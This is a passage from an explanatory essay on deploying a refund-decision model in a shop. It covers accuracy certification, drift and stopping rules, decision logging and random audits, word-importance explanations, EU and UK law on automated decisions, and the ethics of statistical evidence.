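How quickly a system discards old evidence also matters. Recalibration originally multiplied the weight of old labels by 0.90 in each window. Lowering this factor to 0.80 reduced the share of windows below the target from 57% to 26% for new subjects and from 38% to 22% for swapped labels, at a slightly lower cost. When nothing harmful had happened, the lower factor slightly increased the cost.

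Results on real data were similar. Brom ran the methods on news headlines across ten year-to-year transitions, and retraining only when needed had the lowest average cost in nine of them. The exception was 2013 to 2014, when accuracy dropped most sharply. In that transition, the cost per headline, measured in reviews, was 0.86 for choosing a new threshold in every window and 1.64 for scheduled retraining, compared with 1.00 for reviewing every headline.

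I would therefore change the shop's threshold before replacing its model. Changing the threshold requires no training, and if no threshold passes the test, every request goes to an employee. But even with this method, accuracy was below the target in 37% of windows after the new subjects appeared, so the shop also needs a rule for when to stop acting without human review.

### Preparing for the changes one can foresee

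Much of the preparation costs little. The shop can take its 500 labelled calibration requests, add typing errors, remove the accents and run them through the model again. The right decisions stay the same, so the shop needs no new labels, and the run costs about two cents at Jev's launch price. It can also test machine translations of the requests, though real Portuguese customers may also ask for different things. The altered copies show how much a change lowers accuracy, but they don't count as new independent cases.

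If accuracy falls too far, the shop can certify one threshold on the original requests and another on the altered ones, and use the higher. Saeed and colleagues tried a similar rule that used data from other tasks instead of altered copies. They ran 27 tests under changed conditions with an error limit of 10%. For the larger of their two main models, the error rate exceeded the limit in 2 tests with the stricter threshold, compared with 6 with the ordinary one. The stricter threshold also reduced coverage from 60.1% to 52.7%. They found this rule while analysing their results and say it needs confirmation.

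The shop also needs slack for changes it can't foresee. At its threshold of 0.96, 196 of 200 accepted requests were right, so its estimated slack over the required 95% is three percentage points. But the lower confidence bound is about 95.5%, so the shop can be confident of only half a point, and typing errors alone lowered Jev's accuracy by more than that.

To be confident of a two-point margin, the shop can certify its threshold at 97% while promising only 95%. None of its thresholds would pass that test with the current 500 labels. A threshold with a true accuracy of 98% would pass about 88% of the time if it were tested on 2,000 accepted requests.

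*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the number of labels needed grows when a model's accuracy is only slightly above the target. In its example, an operator wants to certify each of 50 groups at 90% accuracy, with an 80% chance of success per group. Each group needs 450 accepted cases if the model is right 95% of the time, but 13,407 if it is right 91% of the time.

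### Starting without acting

The shop can collect those 2,000 cases by running the program for two weeks without letting it act. The program records what it would have done with each request, while employees decide every request without seeing its answers. The shop would give up about 8,000 euros in savings, but it would get labels from current traffic and test the software around the model as well. The test could reveal faults that the 500 requests prepared by hand would have missed, such as the live system sometimes sending an empty order record.

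A trial of this kind can't show how customers will react once the program acts. They may learn which complaints bring an instant refund and make those complaints more often. The shop should therefore let the program act at first on only a random tenth of the requests above the threshold, for example, or only on refunds for cheap items. It can automate more when checks on those decisions show that the program has stayed accurate.

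### Deciding in advance when to stop

The shop should write its stopping rules before the launch, when nobody yet has savings to defend. The table shows rules it might choose.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The returns policy changes | Suspend automatic decisions at once |
| The vendor releases a new model version, or someone edits the question | Run the new version without acting until it passes the test |
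| A new language or product line appears | Employees decide these requests until the shop has enough labels |
| The share of "grant" answers or of accepted requests jumps | Check extra accepted requests the same day |
| Employees find 6 or more errors among 100 accepted requests checked at random in a week | Suspend automatic decisions |

A policy change requires immediate suspension of action without human review, because the requests may look exactly as before and software that monitors only the inputs would not detect the change. A new model version needs testing even if it seems nearly identical to the old one. Jev 1.13 and 1.14 made the same decision on about 99% of Brom's commands, but changes in the remaining 1% could use up a margin of half a percentage point.

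A sudden change in the mix of a model's answers is a reason to check the model rather than suspend it, because the change may be harmless. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers in each window of 50 cases with the usual mix. This method detected 95% to 99% of changes in class frequency, which confidence-based monitors had missed, but those changes had not reduced the models' accuracy.

The limit of six errors balances false alarms against missed drops in accuracy. If accuracy is still 98%, a sample of 100 contains six or more errors in about 1.5% of weeks, so the shop would suspend the program needlessly about once every 15 months. If accuracy has fallen to 90%, the shop has a 94% chance of detecting the drop in the first week. If it has fallen to 94%, just below the target, the chance is only about 56%. A needless week of suspension costs roughly 4,000 euros in lost savings, so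 a shop that cared more about its commitment could set a lower limit and accept more false alarms.

During a suspension, employees decide every request, so the shop gets labels for easy and hard cases in their true proportions. For the new test, it should use only requests from after the change and fix their number in advance. If a threshold of 0.96 still accepts 40% of requests, the shop would need 1,250 requests, or about four days, to collect 500 accepted cases. Automatic decisions resume only if a threshold passes Learn then Test on the new cases. Each new test has a 5% risk of certifying a bad threshold, so the weekly checks have to continue after the restart.

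## Auditing decisions after they are made

Suppose a customer complains in December that the program refused a refund in October. The shop can use a log to find out exactly what the program did with the request, a random sample of past decisions to estimate how often it gets such requests wrong, and experiments on the model to investigate what the decision was based on. None of these methods can replace another, since the shop may be able to reconstruct every step of a decision that was wrong.

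### Reconstructing a decision

The log needs an entry like this for every request, accepted or escalated.

| Stored item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and the order record, exactly as the program sent them |
| Question and options | Full wording, definitions and order of the options |
| Model and time | Jev 1.14.0, 14 October, 14:02 |
| Full reply | Refuse 0.97, grant 0.02, "the file does not settle this" 0.01 |
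| Correction | Temperature 1.3, fitted on 1 October; corrected confidence 0.93 |
| Threshold | 0.90, in force since 1 October |
| Action | Refused without review, email sent at 14:03 |
| Later events | Complaint, audit result, reversal |

The correction and the threshold need their own entries in the log because the shop will change both. If the log contained only the 0.97 estimate and the shop later raised its threshold to 0.95, a reader in December could not tell whether the program had followed the rules in force in October.

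*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) lists the properties that such a record should have. A reviewer should be able to identify the model version and threshold policy behind a result (traceability) and rerun the evaluation from stored data (replayability). The record should also keep the model's probabilities separate from the policy that turns them into actions. The shop can then apply a threshold of 0.95 to October's stored probabilities and count how many more requests employees would have received. It can't count the errors this would have prevented, because nobody has labelled those requests. Chandrasekaran describes these properties as aids to review, not guarantees of correctness.

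Replaying the shop's own rule on a stored reply always gives the same result, because the rule is ordinary code without randomness. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) builds a decision procedure on this principle. The procedure takes one language model's answer, asks again with a different prompt or model, and acts only if the answers agree. The record contains every raw answer with its model, prompt, settings and time, so anyone can repeat the comparison exactly, even though the hosted models did not reproduce their own answers.

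*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, calls asking a hosted model the same question later "a new experiment". The recorder therefore has a mode that reruns the program with the model's stored replies instead of new ones.

Calling a model again can't prove what it returned the first time, because the new reply can differ from the stored one. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, repeated 50 requests to each of five hosted decision models and got the same choice in 96% to 100% of cases. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), Jev gave the same label in all three runs for 97.1% of 1,710 pairs, and each of the other 49 pairs had at least one score between 0.4 and 0.6.

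Once a vendor retires a version, the shop also can no longer run experiments on it, such as testing whether it would have granted the refund if the order record had been complete. A shop that runs an open model can avoid this by keeping the model file. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) suggests several weaker standards for cases where exact replay is impossible, the last of which is to reconstruct the evidence that justified each decision. That is usually enough for a refund complaint.

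### Finding errors among accepted requests

Suppose the shop has now labelled enough requests to certify a threshold of 0.90, so the program accepts 6,000 of the 10,000 requests each month and employees read the other 4,000. At the error rates in the shop's test sample, the model is wrong on 180 of the accepted requests (3%) and 1,080 of the requests employees read (27%).

Employees see only the 27% of requests that are escalated. If the error rate among accepted requests rose from 3% to 8%, the escalated requests could look the same as before. For example, if the model misread a new clause in the returns policy with a confidence of 0.99, none of the affected requests would reach an employee.

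Customers complain about wrong refusals but rarely about refunds they should not have received, so the shop can't rely on complaints to find wrong refunds. It needs an audit sample, a random selection of accepted requests that an employee checks after the program has acted. Auditing 5% of the 6,000 means checking 300 requests a month, which costs 1,500 euros. The 100 weekly checks in the shop's stopping rules come to slightly more. The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds, calculated the same way as the bounds for the threshold.

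| Errors among 300 | Estimated error rate | Upper bound | Errors among 6,000 at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 60 |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% | about 150 |
| 9 | 3% | 5.2% | about 310 |

A shop with a true error rate of 3% should expect about nine errors in a monthly sample of 300 requests, slightly too many to confirm its 95% accuracy target. Combining three such months, with 27 errors in 900 requests, would lower the upper bound on the error rate to 4.1%, provided that accuracy was the same in all three.

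Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use such spot checks to adjust the threshold itself. Their aim is to keep the share of the model's errors that nobody checks close to a limit $\alpha$. A person checks every case below the threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of the cases above it. Each time a person finds an error, the threshold $\tau$ changes by

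$$\Delta\tau = \eta\,\frac{1 - \pi - \alpha}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability with which that case was due for a check and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Let $\alpha$ be 10%, $\gamma$ 5% and $\eta$ 0.001. An error below the threshold, where $\pi = 1$, lowers it by 0.0001. An error from a spot check raises it by 0.017, because that error stands for about 20 in the accepted pile.

The method needs no assumption about the data or calibration. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that go unchecked lies within $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$ of the limit, where $n$ is the expected number of errors the model makes. For the shop, which can expect 15,120 errors a year, this margin is about 7 percentage points after a year. If errors were ten times rarer, the margin would be 67 points, and the guarantee would be nearly worthless. Checking requests in daily batches instead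 of one by one also widens the margin, to about 50 points. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits unchecked errors as a share of all decisions. With the shop's numbers, that share would exceed its limit by at most 0.85 points after a year.

### Rare harms and small groups

A 5% sample often misses rare events. Suppose criminals hijack customer accounts and get three refunds accepted a month, each costing the shop 2,000 euros. Each refund has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the sample misses all three in 86% of months. There is a 16% chance that it misses all 36 in a year, by which time the shop would have lost 72,000 euros.

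A sample can also contain too few cases from a small group to show that the group's error rate is low. A 5% sample of the 300 accepted requests in Portuguese contains about 15. Even if all 15 decisions are right, the group's error rate could be as high as 18%.

The shop can sample some groups more heavily if it knows each group's sampling rate and weights the results to match. Suppose it checks 100 of the 300 Portuguese requests and 200 of the other 5,700, and finds 20 and 4 errors. Each Portuguese error stands for 3 errors and each of the others for 28.5, so the estimate is 60 + 114 = 174 errors, or 2.9% of all requests. Without the weights, 24 errors in 300 checks would give 8%. To catch the hijacked accounts, the shop could check every refund to a recently changed bank account.

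*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested such weighting in simulations of algorithms that search health records for patients with some condition. Reviewers checked every patient the algorithm had flagged but only a sample of the rest. Ignoring this difference in checking rates gave badly biased results, and weighting by the known rates removed almost all of the bias. The correction worked less well when the chance of a check depended on the patient's true condition. An employee who picks suspicious-looking refunds to check creates this problem, because nobody knows how likely the employee was to pick each one.

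Ordinary code should make the random draw. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four language models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. Three rarely selected any. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, came close to the required rate, but in one batch of 1,008 requests it chose 17 of the 18 whose ID numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the range and none of the other 990. Anyone who could choose those numbers could have avoided review. When Ezaki and colleagues supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases.

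### Auditors who see the answer first

Seeing the program's answer can sway an auditor, as AI suggestions swayed radiologists in the mammography experiment. If swayed auditors miss a third of the errors in a sample of 300 decisions that contains nine, they find six, and the shop estimates its error rate at 2% instead of 3%. If they miss half of all errors and find none in the sample, the upper limit on the true rate is about 2% instead of 1%.

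*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, used to audit a model's training and test data. Three reviewers judged the same 400 items, drawn at random from 6,913 accepted items, without seeing the models' judgements, the reference answer or each other's answers. They discussed disagreements only afterwards and recorded their reasons.

The shop can have its auditors write down "grant" or "refuse" before the software shows them what the program did. It can also add 30 old requests whose decisions it knows are wrong. If the auditors catch 24 of them, their detection rate is 80%, and the shop should divide the number of errors they find among the other requests by 0.8 to estimate the true number. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this correction is probably too small.

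These precautions matter because an auditor's mistakes make the audit less reliable. Gibbs and colleagues assume an auditor who is always right, but the bookkeeping reviewers in Sinha and Pandey's study sometimes made mistakes.

### What the decision rested on

A decision model writes no text, so it gives no reasons. A person can look for them by deleting words from the input and watching the probability. The importance of a word $w$ is

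$$I_w = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without } w),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the option that the model chose. Suppose the model gives "grant" a probability of 0.95 for a kettle that "arrived with a cracked lid", and 0.40 when the word "cracked" is missing. The word's importance is 0.55.

To test whether a ranking of words by importance is faithful to the model, Brom deletes the words one at a time in that order and plots the probability the model still assigns to its decision. The area under this curve is small if the probability drops early. Brom compares it with the area for words deleted in random order, since deleting enough words will lower the probability of any decision.

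On average, the rankings were informative. In four tests with versions of Laya, the area was between 0.49 and 0.63 when the most important words were deleted first, and between 0.68 and 0.79 when words were deleted in random order. But results varied greatly between single decisions. For a Portuguese question about the time difference between two places, the model's probability was 0.997, and deleting one word removed almost all of it. For a request about calendar notifications, the probability was 0.9999, and deleting any single word changed nothing because the remaining words were enough.

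The model's confidence did not distinguish these two situations. Across decisions, the correlation between confidence and area ranged from −0.38 to +0.25, and its sign depended on the model version and the language. So a confidence of 0.99 in a decision is no reason to trust an explanation of it. The exact correlations may be somewhat unreliable, because the measure has little room to vary when the starting probability is close to 1 and texts with missing words are unlike anything in the training data.

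A more thorough method calculates each word's Shapley value, which is its average effect across every combination of words. Brom did this for inputs of up to eight words and split longer ones into eight pieces. This requires at most 256 versions of the text and costs about 0.06 US cents per decision with Jev. In all six comparisons, removing text in the order of these rankings made decisions collapse faster than using rankings from single deletions. Confidence was still a poor guide to which rankings were faithful.

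Because Jev rounds its probabilities, a result of 1.00 both with and without a word doesn't show whether the word's effect was zero or large. Brom could establish that at least one word or piece mattered in 60% to 70% of Jev's decisions, but could identify the most important one in only 17% to 21%. The piece with the largest estimated effect changed between versions 1.13 and 1.14 in 9% to 10% of cases, so an explanation of October's refusal has to come from the version used in October.

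A test that takes less effort is to send the model an empty file. With five options, its answer should match its answer to the full text about 20% of the time by chance. Jev's answers matched in 27% to 29% of cases, and those from a version of Laya trained further on such commands matched in 42%. That version had apparently learned which answers were common and favoured them even with no text to read.

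A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason for a decision. For example, an accurate explanation of the fake-news detector's decisions would have shown that it relied on exclamation marks.

### Requiring evidence before acting

Explanations come after the decision. An operator can instead make the program find its evidence first and escalate the case if it can't. Liu and Chen (2026), in *VERA-8B*, describe such a system for company reports filed with the US securities regulator. The model looks for nine kinds of accounting risk and must support each one with a quotation. For a quotation $e$ and a risk $k$, the software calculates

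$$G_k(e) = q(e)\,s_k(e)\,v_k(e)\,(1 - z(e)),$$

in which every term is 0 or 1. The first three terms are 1 if the words appear exactly in the report, if their section and context fit, and if they support this particular risk. The term $z$ is 1 if the passage only describes the past or a problem that the company has already fixed. The system flags a risk without review only if $G$ is 1 and the model is confident enough.

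The system automatically flagged 76 of 310 test reports, cleared 182 and sent the other 52 to a person. Five of the 258 automatic decisions (1.94%) were wrong. None of the cleared reports was an error, so all five errors were among the 76 flags, an error rate of 6.6%. Every automatic flag had verified evidence, so a genuine and relevant quotation is not enough to make a decision right. The system also failed the statistical test that Liu and Chen had set for certifying it, and they issued no certificate.

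Two other designs, unlike Liu and Chen's, leave an auditor with no passage to check. Chejarla's procedure requires only that several answers agree. It automated 70% of items, but it acted on 16% of the model's errors, so roughly 5% of its automatic decisions were wrong. Chandrasekaran trains the model to answer "to be decided" when the evidence is insufficient. Of 14,064 test examples that should have received this answer, 20% got a "yes" or "no" instead, at an average confidence of about 0.7. The three systems did different tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

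The shop's model can't write quotations, but the program can check the order record itself. Before refusing a refund as late, it could require a recorded delivery date more than 30 days old. This would stop refusals based on an empty record. It would not have helped the customer who returned the jacket after 33 days, because the delivery date was correct and the relevant evidence was in the parcel tracking.

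### Brom's validation protocol

Brom recommends labelling every claim about a decision model by its source, which can be the vendor's documentation, with the date someone read it, the program's code in a stated version, or a measurement that others can repeat. Any other claim counts as not published, and nobody should assert it. For example, "Jev is calibrated" rests on documentation until the shop tests it, and "the program acts at 0.90" rests on code. The dates are necessary because documentation changes. Between 29 September and 20 October 2026, TypeSafe's documentation went from text-only input to experimental support for images, which made an undated statement that Jev reads only text false.

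For the decisions themselves, Brom turns seven operational controls into measurements. The last column shows how the shop could apply them.

| Control | What to measure | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Format, language and length of the input | Escalate messages that are too long for the model |
| Signals | Disagreements with a second, independent model | Run a small classifier trained on past decisions |
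| Logging | Input, question, options, model version and probabilities | Keep the record described above |
| Drift | Results on a fixed set of cases, repeated over time | Send the same 200 old requests every week |
| Anomaly | Shifts in the mix of answers, odd distributions, the answer to an empty file | Count "grant" answers daily |
| Escalation | Accepted-case accuracy, with a lower confidence bound | Use the certified threshold |
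| Verification | A random sample of accepted cases | Audit 300 a month |

The first control is easy to neglect. The multilingual version of Laya reads at most 1,024 tokens and cuts off the rest without a warning, which could remove the deciding sentence from a long complaint. The weekly run of 200 old requests costs less than a cent at Jev's launch price. It would reveal a change in a vendor's model but not in the shop's customers, because the requests stay the same.

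None of the seven requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed service can use them all. They also overlap less than they seem to. For example, a second model may repeat the first one's confident errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch found, and only the random audit would then reveal them.

### When a later audit can replace review

A 5% audit finds about 9 of the shop's 180 monthly errors and leaves the other 171 uncorrected. The audit is still the better choice here because the errors cost little. Having employees review all 6,000 accepted requests beforehand would cost 30,000 euros and prevent at most 9,000 euros of losses. Prior review would pay for itself if an average error cost more than 167 euros.

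The audit is most useful when something breaks. Suppose a fault raises the error rate to 10%, and every error is a wrongly refused refund that costs 100 euros because customers leave. If the program decides 1,400 requests in a week, its 140 errors would cost 14,000 euros. The weekly check of 100 requests has a 94% chance of detecting the rise in errors. Employees can then use the log to reread the week's 1,400 decisions for 7,000 euros and pay the missing refunds. If an apology and a late refund reduce the cost of each error to 10 euros, the total is 8,400 euros. It would be much lower if employees could use the log to pick out the affected requests.

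Auditing decisions afterward only works if the check comes before the harm is permanent. If refused customers usually leave within three days, a weekly check is too late. To collect 100 checks in three days, the shop would have to audit 17% of accepted requests instead of 7%. The evidence must also still exist, and it may not if the carrier deletes its tracking data after two weeks. Somebody must also have the authority to reverse decisions. Wrongly granted refunds are harder to correct than wrong refusals, because few customers send the money back.

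An employee who approves 200 suggestions a day before they take effect may catch fewer errors per request than an auditor who decides ten requests without seeing the program's answer. A shop could reasonably choose to audit a few decisions carefully afterward rather than hurry through many beforehand, if it can reverse those decisions.

When a decision can't be reversed, auditing it afterward protects only the people whose cases come later. If a program can permanently delete customers' accounts for suspected fraud, an employee should approve each deletion first, even if the audit has found no errors for a month.

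## Decisions about people: legal limits and moral objections

The shop can learn from its audit how many of its automatic decisions are wrong, but a customer who was refused a refund has a different complaint, that nobody looked at her case. If the program refuses a fifth of the 6,000 requests it decides each month, it turns away 1,200 customers. At the earlier costs of 100 euros for a wrong refusal, 30 for a wrong grant and 50 for an average error, about 51 of the 180 monthly errors are wrong refusals, so the program is right about roughly 96% of the customers it turns away. Whether that is accurate enough to justify refusing any one of them without human review is partly a legal question and partly a moral one.

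### When European law allows an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

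The prohibition has three exceptions (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

The GDPR's examples of a significant effect are the refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Refusing to take back a 60-euro jacket three days after the deadline probably isn't significant enough to qualify. This is less clear if the customer has a statutory right to the money, and a program that closed customers' accounts would come much closer to qualifying. Customers who get their refund have no reason to object, so almost all the legal risk comes from refusals.

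Often one company produces a probability and another acts on it. A German applicant was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU disagreed. According to the law firm Michalsons, it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

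A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score is relying on that score about as heavily as possible. But not every vendor of a decision model is responsible for its customers' decisions. SCHUFA scores people on its own account, whereas if a vendor processes a shop's data on the shop's instructions, the shop normally remains responsible.

Adding an employee who signs whatever the program suggests doesn't solve the problem either. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. By that standard, an employee who sees only the order record and the model's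 answer does little to protect the customer with the late jacket. The employee has to be able to look up the parcel and overrule the program.

### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the CJEU decided in February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company may meet this duty by explaining how far different data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a complex formula. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. Since the case involved such a small contract, the shop can't assume that small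 sums keep a decision outside these rules.

A decision model suits this kind of explanation fairly well, because anyone can change the input and run it again. The shop could replace the jacket's 33 days with 29. If the answer changes to "grant", the customer learns that the delivery date decided the outcome, and that it is worth sending proof that the jacket spent four days at the pick-up point. Other inputs may also have mattered, though.

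### Changes to the law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception. Turki explains that an equally effective human alternative can currently count against a company's claim that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, such an alternative would no longer be enough by itself to defeat that claim. The change would matter to the shop, whose employees can decide any request for 5 euros.

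The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have wavered on whether to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council text that left the article alone. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, appears to restore part of the proposed change, with a recital under which the fact that a human could make a decision doesn't rule out automating it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, but Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that Parliament still had no position, and negotiations can't begin until it does. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged in December 2026.

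The same package could make explanations harder to get. According to a trade union institute's study that Turki reports on, employers could refuse a worker's request for personal data by arguing that the worker really wants evidence for an employment dispute. The Uber drivers had used such requests to find out how the company's software treated them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those for credit checks, hiring and eligibility for public benefits. Refund requests are not on the list. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding an output or stopping the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every decision.

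These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation. That regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Garrigues.

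A company can keep a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk and does not profile people. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but that nobody has issued a method for combining them. Multiplying the two treats a 1% chance of a harm rated 100 as equal to a certain harm rated 1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies putting severity first, and they warn of "risk hacking" if companies can choose their own method.

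The United Kingdom restricts automated decisions less than the EU does. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets companies automate significant decisions on almost any lawful basis. Companies must tell the person about the decision, hear their objections, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The UK relies mainly on correcting decisions afterwards, whereas Article 22 requires a justification for automating them at all.

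A low error rate replaces the safeguards under none of these rules.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does accuracy affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, reform pending | It is not one of the exceptions, but a company that may automate should keep errors to a minimum |
| SCHUFA ruling | Binding | No, the test is how strongly the decision relies on the score |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Binding | No, a person can demand an explanation of a correct decision too |
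| AI Act, human oversight | Not yet applicable | Accuracy is a separate duty, though a low risk of harm can take some systems out of the category |
| UK rules | In force | No, the safeguards are the same at any error rate |

### Ninety-nine gatecrashers in a hundred

Suppose 100 people watched a match, and 99 of them climbed the fence without paying. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, and has no other evidence. The probability that this person did not pay is 99%, far above the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply. Many people still feel the court should not hold the spectator liable. They would accept the word of a guard who testified to seeing the spectator climb the fence, although guards misidentify people more than 1% of the time.

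Philosophers have offered several explanations for this intuition. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that statistical evidence lacks sensitivity, meaning that it would have been almost the same if the accused had been innocent. If this spectator had bought a ticket, nearly everyone else would still have climbed the fence, but the guard would probably not have reported seeing this spectator climb it. The table compares the two kinds of evidence, assuming that the organiser sues all 100 spectators and that the guard is right about 80% of those who paid and 80% of those who did not.

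| Basis for the judgment | Non-payers held liable | Chance that the one payer is held liable | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 99% figure | 99 of 99 | 100% | 99 |
| The guard's word | about 79 of 99 | 20% | about 80 |

The court makes far fewer errors with the figure, but the one person who paid has no chance of being cleared. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, so an operator should also calculate how often the program refuses people who deserve a "yes". In the shop, about 4,720 of the 6,000 automatic decisions involve customers an employee would have refunded, and the program refuses 51 of them, or 1.1%. On the whole, the program's answers depend on the facts of the request.

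For some types of request, a program's answers may not depend on the fact that matters. Suppose 100 customers return goods a few days late, and parcel tracking would clear four of them. A program without tracking data can refuse all 100 with 96% accuracy. Like the spectator with the ticket, those four customers are wrongly grouped with the rest, and the program would have refused them wherever their parcels had been.

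Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think courts should exclude bare statistics because of their effect on incentives, not because sensitive evidence matters for its own sake. A spectator who will be liable whether or not he pays has no legal reason to buy a ticket. The strength of this effect varies, since many people pay because they are honest, and few know what evidence a court would accept. It could be strong in the shop, where a truthful customer would do no better than a liar if the program refused every claim of an empty parcel because most such claims were false.

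Another explanation is that the court would be judging the spectator by what other people did. On this view, a person has a claim to be treated as an individual, and the judge must seriously consider whether this person is an exception.

The usual reply is that all evidence is partly statistical. A guard's word counts only because guards are usually right, and a fingerprint counts only because two people's prints rarely match. A judge who denies bail to an unemployed defendant with a drug problem is also generalising from other defendants, usually in ways nobody has tested. Courts have accepted DNA matches from database searches, where the case may rest largely on how rare the profile is. Treating like cases alike also means comparing people on a few features and ignoring the rest, so the reference class problem arises for judges as much as for models.

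Insisting on individual evidence can also hurt the weaker party. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia presented a study finding that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive that sentence than people who killed Black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four because the study didn't show that anyone had discriminated against him personally. Individual evidence can also be wrong, and a spectator who loses because a guard was mistaken suffers the same injustice as one who loses because of a percentage.

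The reply is enough to reject a general ban on statistical evidence, but it is weaker against an objection concerning what people can do about a wrong decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, raises this objection by arguing that software often replaces a bureaucracy rather than a single person. Bureaucracies have developed protections against arbitrary officials, such as fixed rules, stated reasons and a right to appeal, and automation can remove them.

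One of the chapter's examples is a system for deciding who receives a publicly funded carer. The form asked whether the applicant had any foot problems, and an assessor recorded none because the applicant was an amputee. A decision model that reads free text can take in more facts like this than a form can. But it can't ask a question or look up a parcel, and the customer doesn't know which missing detail would have changed the answer.

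The puzzle is hardest when no further evidence exists. The court then has to choose between wronging one honest spectator and letting 99 gatecrashers go, and the choice depends on how much worse it considers the first error. Most operators can get more evidence. If the organiser can ask to see the ticket, the 99% figure doesn't justify skipping that check. The same applies to late returns, because the shop's employees can look up a parcel.

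### Whether a person would decide better

Human decisions need supporting evidence as much as automated ones do. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a system with the process it would replace, which is often a mixture of rules, priority lists and individual discretion. They also cite cases in which people gained little from working with a model. In one large pilot study, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers. A widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis missed 67% of cases, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients, enough to make staff stop paying attention to them.

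The evidence on whether people catch a model's errors is mixed. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so this kind of human oversight would not have protected the applicants.

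In a US county where a model scored reports of child neglect and abuse, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that experienced staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could consult the caller's account and the family's records, so they had a basis for disagreeing.

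A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, also gives some support to human judgement. Judges saw a risk assessment for some arrested people and not for others. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the assessments did not detectably improve the judges' bail decisions, but that following them automatically would generally have been worse than leaving decisions to the judges. These assessments were simple scores based on a few facts about the defendant, and a modern decision model that uses the whole file might do better.

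This evidence suggests giving reviewers information that the model lacks and, as in the audits, hiding the model's answer from them at first. It doesn't show that people are always better or always worse than the model. The shop could have employees review every refusal this way and automate only the refunds it grants. Reviewing 1,200 refusals costs 6,000 euros a month and, if the employees make no mistakes, prevents about 5,100 euros of losses. The net cost is about 900 euros, or 75 cents for each customer the program would have refused.

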